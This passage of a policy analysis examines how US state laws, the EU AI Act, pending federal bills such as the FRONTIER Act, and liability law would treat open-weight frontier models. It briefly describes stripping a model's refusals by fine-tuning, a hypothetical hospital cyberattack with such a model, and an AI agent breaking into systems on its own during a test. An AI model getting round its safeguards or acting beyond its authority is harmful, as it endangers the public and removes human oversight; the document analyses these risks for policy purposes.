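| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10^25, costing more than $10 million | About 120,000 |
| EU, original compute known | More than 4 × 10^25 | About 160,000 |
| EU, original compute unknown | More than 3.3 × 10^24 | About 13,000 |

The start-up is far below all of these thresholds. The fallback rule matters more to a company that trains an existing model extensively, as Anysphere may have done to make Composer. If the original developer doesn't disclose its compute, the threshold at which such a company becomes a regulated provider is one-twelfth as high in this example.

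Start-ups planning to sell in Europe have more reason to worry about a licence that excludes the EU, as Meta's licence for Llama 4 partly did, than about how much fine-tuning they do. A company that first supplies its model to a business outside the EU usually remains the model's provider when that business sells a product in Europe. But if the company has clearly excluded use in the EU, the business becomes the provider instead, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. A start-up could then have a model developer's duties without having trained anything, and it would lack much of the information needed to fulfil them, such as details of the training data.

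The Commission's guidelines on these questions are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently. The start-up may also have duties under other parts of the Act if its product counts as a high-risk medical system, whether the model inside it is open or closed.

The high thresholds protect ordinary developers from rules they could not afford to follow. But removing a frontier model's refusals takes very little compute, so someone who does this and publishes the result is not normally a frontier-model developer under any of these laws. The original company must assess and describe its own release, but in the three states nobody has to publish a transparency report for the altered version. Victims of an attack with that version would have to rely on other law, because New York's act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations and Illinois's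 Senate-passed text does the same.

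## What the pending US bills would add

Congress had passed none of the main proposals on frontier models by December 2026. Most of them would let the federal government stop the release of a dangerous model, a power that the three state laws do not create. That power would be hard to use once a model's weights are public, as the most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, shows. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

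### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September.

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that the same two members released in June. LawAI reports that Trahan supported the draft because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less and gave the others 15 days to report incidents. It would also have overridden state laws on model development for three years. The bill has no such exemption and cuts the deadline to 72 hours. It would permanently override a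 narrower set of state laws.

Like the state laws, the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts their developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model above the threshold | Transparency report at release, incident reports within 72 hours |
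| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Safety framework, yearly outside audit, registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois, where an auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Publishing the weights increases both the benefits and the risk, because more people can use the model and nobody can take it back. The bill doesn't explain how to weigh savings for thousands of businesses against a small chance of a mass-casualty attack, so two competent verifiers could disagree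 about the same release.

Verifiers would probably be cautious. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. A verifier would lose much less by being too strict about a useful model.

Even so, a verifier can't block a release. The company has 14 days to say how it will address any recommended corrections, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. The bill itself doesn't require the company to wait for this exchange to finish before publishing weights, although Commerce could write rules that make some corrections mandatory.

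### How the bill treats published weights

The bill defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, though it never uses the term "open-weight". It also lists releasing weights as a "substantial modification" to an existing model. If publishing a model's weights calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, a company that already sells access to the model would therefore need a new transparency report.

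Meta took this route with Muse Spark 1.2 and published the weights before its full evaluation report. The bill would have required Meta to disclose the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments, at least in outline, by the time it released the weights. But the model's training may have taken fewer than 10^26 operations, in which case the requirement would not apply. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold by regulation but could not lower it to cover smaller or distilled models.

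Developers wouldn't need permission to publish weights. Sharing them with outside testers first wouldn't count as deployment, so a developer could release a model in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and would have to provide the report only when it opened the model to everyone.

The rules on incidents fit open models badly. In the state laws, unauthorised access to weights or loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. The bill drops that condition, so any "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights is an incident. Whether a modification is unauthorised presumably depends on the licence. If a developer's licence forbids users to remove safeguards, the developer would have to report every such removal it learned about. If it released the same model under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone modify the weights, it would have nothing to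 report, so a developer could avoid reporting by permitting the changes that worry regulators most.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier developer could cover companies that only fine-tune. It applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model with enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the bill counts the original training run towards that total. A lawyer could argue that a start-up which fine-tunes a frontier model counts as having used the original company's 10^26 operations. The sponsors probably didn't intend this. Illinois's law has a similar ambiguity, but its main penalties apply only to large developers. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately, applies to all frontier developers, including those with no revenue. Adding a sentence that limits the definition to a company's own computing would solve the problem.

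The bill is also unclear about marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". If anyone can download a Chinese model that gives the same help, an American developer could argue that its own model creates no catastrophic risk of this kind. But a separate clause, like the one in SB 53, supports the opposite reading because it doesn't treat other foundation models as public sources. Courts would have to reconcile the two. The developer's argument would not work for cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, since the bill lists those separately and covers them whether or not other models can do the same.

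### Emergency orders

The bill's biggest addition to existing law would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". As in the state laws, a catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage.

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, which rests on a preliminary judgment and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too imminent to wait. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. Anyone bound by an order who violates it faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful.

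The Secretary may issue a narrow order that restricts particular channels of access or requires particular safeguards, and could therefore let a company sell access to a model through its API while forbidding it to publish the weights. Such an emergency order would temporarily ban one open release. With two renewals, a final order would last 270 days, more than twice the recent four-month gap between open and closed models. By then another developer might well have published an equally capable model.

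Commerce can use the power this way only if it learns about the danger before release, and the bill gives it little warning. A developer can publish its transparency report at the same time as the weights. Only very large developers have a verifier with continuing access, who must alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A smaller developer could publish dangerous weights before anyone at Commerce had heard of the model. The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis mentions another possible source of warning, a June 2026 executive order under which some developers can voluntarily show models to the government before release.

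### An order that arrives after the download

Suppose the company from the earlier example, with $100 billion in revenue, publishes its weights on 1 March. A week later, researchers show that a cheaply fine-tuned copy can shut down a regional power grid without human help. On 10 March, after 30,000 people have downloaded the weights, the Secretary serves a provisional order without notice, suspending all deployment.

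The company has until 20 March to ask for a hearing. If it waits until that day, the Secretary has until 19 April to decide. The provisional order lapses on 24 April, so the Secretary must issue a final order by then. A final order issued on that day would run until 23 July. The company can't ask a court to review the order on ordinary legal grounds until it is final, though it can argue earlier that the power itself is unconstitutional.

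Besides the developer and its affiliates, an order binds anyone who knows about it and acts "in concert or participation" with them in the suspended activity. American courts use similar wording for injunctions. There it generally covers people who help the named party evade the order, but not strangers acting independently. If courts read the bill the same way, the order would have these effects:

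| Who has the weights | Does the order bind them? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | Yes | It removes its download page and switches off its API |
| A website distributing the developer's official copy | Probably, once it knows of the order | New downloads from that page stop |
| An inference host with a contract with the developer | Probably, once it knows of the order | The host's customers lose access |
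| An inference host using the weights under an open licence | Probably not | It can keep selling access |
| A start-up running its own fine-tuned version | Probably not | It can keep using the model |
| An attacker with a private copy | No | None |

An order under the bill automatically applies to any model made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the original weights, and to later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, which would include distilled models. This would stop the developer from publishing a slightly altered model under a new name. But these clauses don't determine who must obey the order. They wouldn't require a third party to delete a fine-tuned copy, or make the developer responsible for what the third party does with it.

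The Secretary couldn't close the gap by issuing separate orders to hosts and start-ups, because the power covers only the actions of frontier developers, and most hosts have never trained a frontier model. Congress could extend the power to large inference hosts, but that would work only for the largest models, not for those that run on a laptop.

Hosts might well choose to stop offering the model, to protect their reputations or avoid lawsuits. The order would also warn power companies that they need to strengthen their defences. Both effects could be valuable, but the Secretary could achieve much the same with a public announcement.

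### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the government had much more control over two closed models than it would have had over open-weight ones. An export-control order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ended everyone's access without anyone having to trace copies.

The FRONTIER Act would limit this kind of action. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued on that ground under export-control law would be unenforceable, and the developer could challenge it in federal court in Washington. Under the bill's procedure, Anthropic would have had a right to a hearing where the government had to justify the order, and to a written list of conditions for lifting it.

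An administration could still avoid these limits by giving a different reason for acting, because they apply only to actions based wholly or substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. An order based on foreign espionage, for example, might fall outside them even if officials were also worried about an attack. Courts would have to decide what the real reason was, often from classified evidence.

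### Overriding state laws

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas connected with catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at, so the word "new" may not spare laws already on the books.

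For a company that publishes weights, this would replace three overlapping sets of paperwork with one, but it could also bring larger fines. A large company that released a model without the required report and took 30 days to fix the violation could owe $30 million, compared with at most $1 million under California's law. For the company in the example, $30 million is only 0.03% of annual revenue.

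States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, so ordinary negligence claims should survive. Read literally, the bill would also leave states free to prohibit the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, as SB 1047 would have done, because such a law doesn't concern disclosure, audits or incident reports. States could not, however, require an outside body's approval before release. Companies that want a single national rule for open models would not fully get it from this bill.

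Many safety and consumer groups oppose replacing state laws with federal ones. In a September letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), they asked Congress to set minimum standards and let states go further. They also asked for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent evaluations. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by letting Commerce set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks and requiring independent assessment of the largest developers, but it would not let states go further.

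### The Senate draft

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes the terms as Reuters reported them in September, before the senators had published any text. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

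The Commerce Secretary might be able to ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). For an open model, that proof would mostly concern work done before release. A company that had tested only the version with its safeguards intact would struggle to show that its steps were reasonable.

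The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts. These decisions matter more for open releases than for closed ones, because an open developer that fails a test can't add filters and try again. They would affect open releases most if testers assumed that someone would remove the safeguards.

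### Anthropic's draft

Politico revealed on 16 October that Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives its main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would assess each developer periodically and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

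*Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) reports that Commerce would then have to ask a judge to block the release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would act first and a court would review the decision later. Going to court first protects companies from a careless or politically motivated order, which Anthropic has had reason to fear since June. But if the developer is about to publish weights, even a few days of argument could be too long unless the judge can temporarily block the release.

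In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) says the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The June order supports that view, since the government acted without first persuading a judge. Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies" but agreed to revise the draft after safety advocates criticized it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

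The draft also differs from what Amodei asked for in July, a test before every release of a sufficiently capable model. Periodic assessments could miss a model that a company trains and publishes between them. The next assessment could still lead to a useful correction if the model is closed, but it would come too late for an open model whose weights are already public. The draft gives little support to critics who accused Anthropic of seeking rules that only closed models could satisfy, because its high bar for blocking a release would also protect open developers.

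### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reports, greater transparency, civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger rules. Critics say the bill would in effect require a licence to publish weights and hold laboratories responsible for other people's fine-tuning. The announcement mentions neither measure and doesn't discuss open weights. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text.

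An emergency power lets a company publish unless an official finds a danger, whereas a licence requires an official to agree first. Maloy said that companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. To achieve that, a bill could require either a published report, which open developers could manage, or official approval, which would justify the critics' first charge.

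Their second criticism also depends on wording that the sponsors had not yet settled. A rule could require a laboratory to test how easily others could make its model dangerous, as SB 1047 would have done. OpenAI did this voluntarily for gpt-oss, so the rule would be demanding but possible to follow. If a rule instead penalised the laboratory for whatever other people later did with the weights, no amount of testing could guarantee compliance, and a cautious company would keep its models closed.

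### Mandatory testing and Chinese models

An older Senate bill comes closer to requiring permission. In 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The stated purpose of the bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is to give Congress evidence for future oversight. Even if models did not have to pass the tests, the bill would give officials the early warning that the FRONTIER Act mostly lacks.

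None of these proposals would have much effect on models published in China. The FRONTIER Act covers developers operating in "foreign commerce", so the Secretary could in theory serve an order on Moonshot. Moonshot could ignore the order, and most of its American users would not be bound by it. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had no commercial agreements with the Chinese developers whose models they used, which would make it hard to argue that the two companies were acting in concert with those developers.

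Restricting Chinese models would therefore take other measures, such as a trade blacklist or liability rules for American hosts. The FRONTIER Act would allow these if they were justified by espionage or supply-chain security rather than by an imminent catastrophe. When a ban on Chinese models was being discussed in July 2026, Masnick compared the arguments for it to those behind the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because TikTok needs app stores and a company's servers to keep working, while a downloaded model needs neither. A ban could stop a law-abiding company such as Airbnb from running Qwen, but it could not stop a criminal who had already downloaded the model.

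## Liability for harm done with a modified open model

An attacker who uses a downloaded model may be abroad, unidentified or unable to pay damages, so victims will look for someone else to sue. The company that published the weights is an obvious target because it has money. No court appears to have decided such a case, so lawyers have to argue from older disputes over guns, factory machines and paint.

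Suppose a large American company publishes the weights of a model that is good at programming. A start-up fine-tunes it to test clients' networks for weaknesses, removes its refusals so that it will do the work, and publishes the modified weights. An attacker downloads the start-up's version and uses it to shut down a hospital group's computers for a week. Patients die because treatment is delayed, and the harm totals $1 billion.

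### Negligence in American courts

Negligence law is mostly state law and varies from state to state. The patients' families would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that its carelessness caused the harm, and that the attacker's crime doesn't relieve it of responsibility.

In many states, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury owes a duty of care to the people it might hurt. But courts hesitate to make companies protect strangers from other people's crimes. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty to shooting victims over how they marketed and distributed guns, partly because so many parties stood between the makers and the shootings. An open-weight developer would rely on cases like that. The families would reply that the developer, unlike a gun maker, could have sold the same service from its own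 servers but chose to give up control. The hospital group might have no claim for its lost income, because many states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses.

Judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose $5 million of extra testing and safety training would have cut the chance of the hospital attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. The expected harm would have fallen by $8 million, from $10 million to $2 million, so skipping the work would have been careless. If the original chance had been 1 in 10,000, the same proportional cut would have reduced the expected harm by only $80,000, and skipping the work would have been reasonable.

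Nobody can estimate such odds precisely, so a court would also look at what other developers do. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss and Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 would help the families' case, because they show that a developer can take these precautions and still publish. Negligence law already requires the reasonable care that SB 1047 would have written into statute, but courts enforce it only after someone has been hurt.

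Causation may be the developer's best defence. The families have to show that the attack probably would not have happened without the release. If the attacker could have downloaded an equally capable model from Moonshot instead, the developer can argue that its own release made no difference. This marginal-risk argument is a good defence for a company that matches a new ability a month after its first release, but it is not available to the company that released it first. The families also need evidence of which model the attacker used, and an attacker who ran it on private machines may have left none.

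Someone else's deliberate crime usually relieves a careless defendant of liability, but not if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant careless. If the developer was careless because it never checked whether its model could attack hospitals, an attack on a hospital is the harm it should have guarded against. The start-up's changes probably don't help the developer much either, because developers have known for years that users strip out refusals, and the hacking ability came with the original weights. The developer would have a better argument if the start-up had added that ability.

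The families have a simpler claim against the start-up, which removed the safeguards and then offered the modified model to everyone, not only its clients. The Apache 2.0 licence won't protect either company from their claims, because it disclaims liability to the software's users and the patients never agreed to it.

The Institute for Law & AI told US senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious misuse of AI, and that courts might adapt slowly because they can only rule on the cases before them. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is the right framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing to the families of people killed, even if there were many deaths.

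### Whether free weights are a product

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful. American law traditionally applied it to physical goods, and courts have disagreed about software. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers relied on it and were poisoned. More recently, in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a judge let a product liability claim over a chatbot go ahead, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. That ruling came early in the case and concerned a finished app. A file of weights does nothing until someone runs it, so a developer could argue it is closer to the mushroom guide than to an app.

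The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of product liability law, which many courts follow, covers companies that give products away to promote another business, so releasing weights for free doesn't by itself rule out liability. That description fits a chip maker or cloud company that publishes weights to sell computing power better than it fits a university. The economic explanation for open releases, that companies publish weights because it makes them money, would therefore be useful evidence for the families.

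The families would still have to identify a defect, and many states require proof that a safer design was reasonably available. In a case involving biology, they could point to removing hazardous material from the training data, but nobody has shown how to remove a model's hacking ability without damaging its ability to write code. A claim that the developer failed to warn users would be no stronger, because a warning would not have stopped the attacker.

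States also disagree about who is responsible after someone alters a product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and New York's highest court held that the machine's maker was not liable for the injury that followed, even if it could have foreseen the change. Many other states hold the maker responsible for foreseeable changes. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI laws, follows the second approach and would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the model. In the hospital case, the developer would have a strong defence under New York's rule, because the start-up removed a safety feature, but almost none under the bill, because developers can foresee that people will remove refusals.

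### The EU's revised directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Meta published Muse Spark Open in October, so it falls under the older rules. However, courts may have to decide whether a copy downloaded next year counts as a new product.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity". A model must meet both conditions, so being free to download is not enough. Muse Spark Open would probably not count as free and open-source software because its licence restricts hosting and some uses. A university's model under Apache 2.0 would probably meet both conditions. The exemption is less clear when a large company publishes a model under Apache 2.0 and earns money from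 it only indirectly, for instance through chips or cloud services. Under the directive, supply for a price or in exchange for most uses of personal data is commercial, and supply free of charge can be too. A court could therefore rule either way on a model such as Gemma or Muse Glimmer.

Even if the exclusion protects the original developer, a business that builds the free model into a commercial product is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own work.

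A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then puts it on the market, counts as a manufacturer too. Where product safety rules don't define a substantial modification, the directive defines it as a change to the product's performance, purpose or type that the original maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and that creates a new hazard or raises the risk. Removing a model's refusals clearly raises the risk, but a careful developer will have foreseen this change and tested for it, as OpenAI did. On a literal reading, the start-up's change would then not be substantial, and only the developer would be the manufacturer. A developer that never considered the risk could pass responsibility on more easily. The EU's legislators can hardly have wanted to reward that failure, and a court might well avoid this result.

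If both companies count as manufacturers, a victim can claim the full amount from either. The start-up avoids liability if the defect lies in a part of the model it didn't change, and the developer avoids it if the defect probably wasn't there when it published the weights. In the hospital case, the start-up would blame the developer for the model's hacking ability, and the developer would blame the start-up for the missing refusals.

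The directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability because a third party's act contributed to the damage. This rule helps the families only if the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A knife isn't defective just because a murderer can use it, and a court might say the same of a capable programming model. The directive suits accidents better. If the start-up had built a medical assistant that gave a patient the wrong dose, the patient would have a good claim, and if the technology made a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court could presume there was one.

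Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to personal property and data. The hospital group would have to sue for its losses under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that several members of the European Parliament are among those calling attention to the gaps in the law after this year's incidents with AI agents.

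### American liability bills

Senior figures close to the Trump administration have argued that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". But Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents on whether the company that built a model or the one that used it should pay. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework that, contrary to Bessent's position, would not hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools. Under that framework, the developer in the hospital case would owe nothing.

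Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), which is critical of the bill, lists four grounds for suing a developer under it: careless design, failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, and a defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the last ground applies even if the developer took "all possible care", but it doesn't cover harm caused by a substantial modification. The bill (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) also counts anyone who substantially modifies an AI system as a developer. Much of the liability for the hospital attack would therefore move to the start-up, although the families could still argue that the original design was careless.

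Large companies would remain attractive targets for lawsuits. A deployer, the bill's term for someone who uses or operates an AI system, can ask a court to drop it from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). An inference host that ran the model unchanged could use this rule to leave the developer as the only defendant.

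The bill would also apply to old releases. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, it covers any lawsuit filed after the bill becomes law, even if the harm and the conduct that caused it came earlier. A closed developer could respond by changing or withdrawing an old model, but an open developer would face the new liability for weights it published years ago and can't recall. Before making a system available, foreign developers would have to name an American agent who can receive lawsuits. If Moonshot refused, the government could seek an order against it, but the weights would still be online.

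Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, released a discussion draft of her CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) on 7 October 2026. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), it would make developers pay for harm that their AI agents cause even if they took reasonable care. The draft addresses a gap in current law, since the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something a person would be prosecuted for, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

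In the hospital case a person did intend the crime, so this gap is not the families' main problem. The CLAIM Act would matter more if the start-up's version had broken into the hospital by itself during a routine test. The Act's effect on open releases would then depend on whose agent the modified model was. If a modified copy on someone else's computer still counted as the original developer's agent, testing could not remove the developer's risk of liability, and a cautious company would keep its models closed. If the agent belonged to whoever modified it, publishing weights would stay fairly safe for the developer, but victims would often have to sue a company with no money.

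A narrower bill on hacking from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would expose both developers and operators of agents to civil and criminal liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would have to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The developer of a closed model can point to filters and monitoring, but the developer of an open model would have to persuade a court that refusals are a reasonable limit even though anyone can remove them cheaply.

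### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, which made it a public nuisance, and that its promises about safety were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a court to change the company's practices and take any profits from them. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

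The facts are much simpler than in the hospital case. OpenAI built the models, ran the test and turned off the safeguards itself, so nobody can blame a fine-tuner or a criminal. A ruling against OpenAI would do little to settle who is responsible for harm done with other people's copies of a model.

The outcome of a lawsuit over an open release could depend more on the legal theory than on the facts. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, and a state can sue to stop one without tracing each injury to the defendant. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, although they no longer controlled the paint. If courts treated dangerous model weights the same way, California could sue the publisher without proving which model an attacker used. Courts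 in other states might not follow. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioid painkillers in 2021, partly because the manufacturer no longer controlled its products after selling them.

The remedies would also work less well for open models. A court could order a developer to test its next model properly, but it could not recall a model already released, and a free model may have earned no profits for the court to take. The deception claim is easier to apply because it depends on what a company told the public. A developer could face this claim if it described an open model as safe without testing modified versions.

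### What liability costs the developer

Economists favour liability because it makes a company count harm to other people among its own costs. Suppose a court in the hospital case assigns 30% of the blame to the developer, 20% to the start-up, which has $2 million, and 50% to the attacker, who is never found. The table shows the developer's expected annual payment if it owes only its own share, and if it must also cover whatever the others can't pay, a rule called joint and several liability. The amounts depend mostly on how likely the harm is.

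| Chance of the attack in a year | Expected total harm | Developer pays only its 30% | Developer covers the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 | $99,800 |
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | $3 million | $9.98 million |

At the lower odds, the cost would be negligible for a large company. At the higher odds, the $3 million cost would cancel the research laboratory's entire gain in the release rule described earlier, while the advertising company would still publish. These figures leave out lawyers' fees and assume that victims always identify the model. If victims could identify it only a quarter of the time, the $3 million would fall to $750,000, and the developer would have too little reason to be careful.

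The same table shows the conflict between compensation and openness. If each defendant owes only its own share, the victims collect $302 million of their $1 billion. Under joint and several liability they collect the full amount, but the developer is also liable for the share of a start-up it never chose to deal with. A closed developer can check its customers, require them to carry insurance or cut them off, whereas a developer that publishes weights has no contract with most downstream developers beyond the licence.

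A company that sells a risky product can add the expected liability to its price. Customers who gain little from the product then stop buying it, and the rest pay for the harm it does. The developer of a free model can't raise its price, so it can only spend more on safety, restrict the licence or withhold the weights. Meta could recover some of the cost from the large hosts that have to negotiate with it, but a developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 can't charge anyone for the licence.

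A developer that gives a model away also keeps little of the benefit. Suppose opening a model is worth $2 million a year to its developer and $50 million to everyone who builds on it, and the expected harm is $10 million. The public is better off with the release, but a developer that expects to pay $3 million in damages will keep the model closed, because it would pay for part of the harm and receive almost none of the benefit. This is a serious argument against applying ordinary product liability to free models, although it is weaker for companies that profit through chips, cloud services or advertising.

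Liability deters small firms too little for the opposite reason. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 each year, the start-up's 20% share has an expected cost of $2 million a year. But the start-up can't lose more than the $2 million it owns, so its real expected cost is $20,000 a year, and it would rationally spend only that much on preventing the attack. Compulsory insurance would give it a stronger reason to be careful, but would also price out many of the volunteers and small companies that adapt open models.

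Even a large company couldn't pay for the worst disasters, so Weil has suggested in earlier work that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to catastrophe. Companies would then pay for the risk while the money can still be collected. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) also argues for changes that would hold AI companies responsible for catastrophic risks.

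### What happened to suppliers of implant materials

There is some evidence that suppliers leave a market when they can be sued over other companies' products. Around 1990, patients began suing DuPont over jaw implants that a small company, Vitek, had made with DuPont's Teflon. Vitek had gone bankrupt, and DuPont was the richest company left to sue. Each implant contained only a few cents' worth of Teflon. DuPont eventually won, but its defence cost tens of millions of dollars. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants also frightened suppliers, and several large chemical companies stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

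In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied the consequences with a difference-in-differences design, comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others, which means innovation declined among the suppliers' customers even though the liability had fallen on the suppliers. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly, presumably because implants were such a small part of their market.

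Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It protects suppliers of implant materials from most of these lawsuits unless they also made or sold the implant, or their material failed to meet the agreed specifications. Patients can still sue the implant's manufacturer.

Like a chemical company that earns a few cents per implant, a company that earns nothing directly from an open-weight model has little reason to accept even a modest chance of an expensive lawsuit. DuPont's experience also suggests that a supplier may leave the market even after winning in court. An American developer that followed the chemical companies could stop publishing weights and keep selling access to its models.

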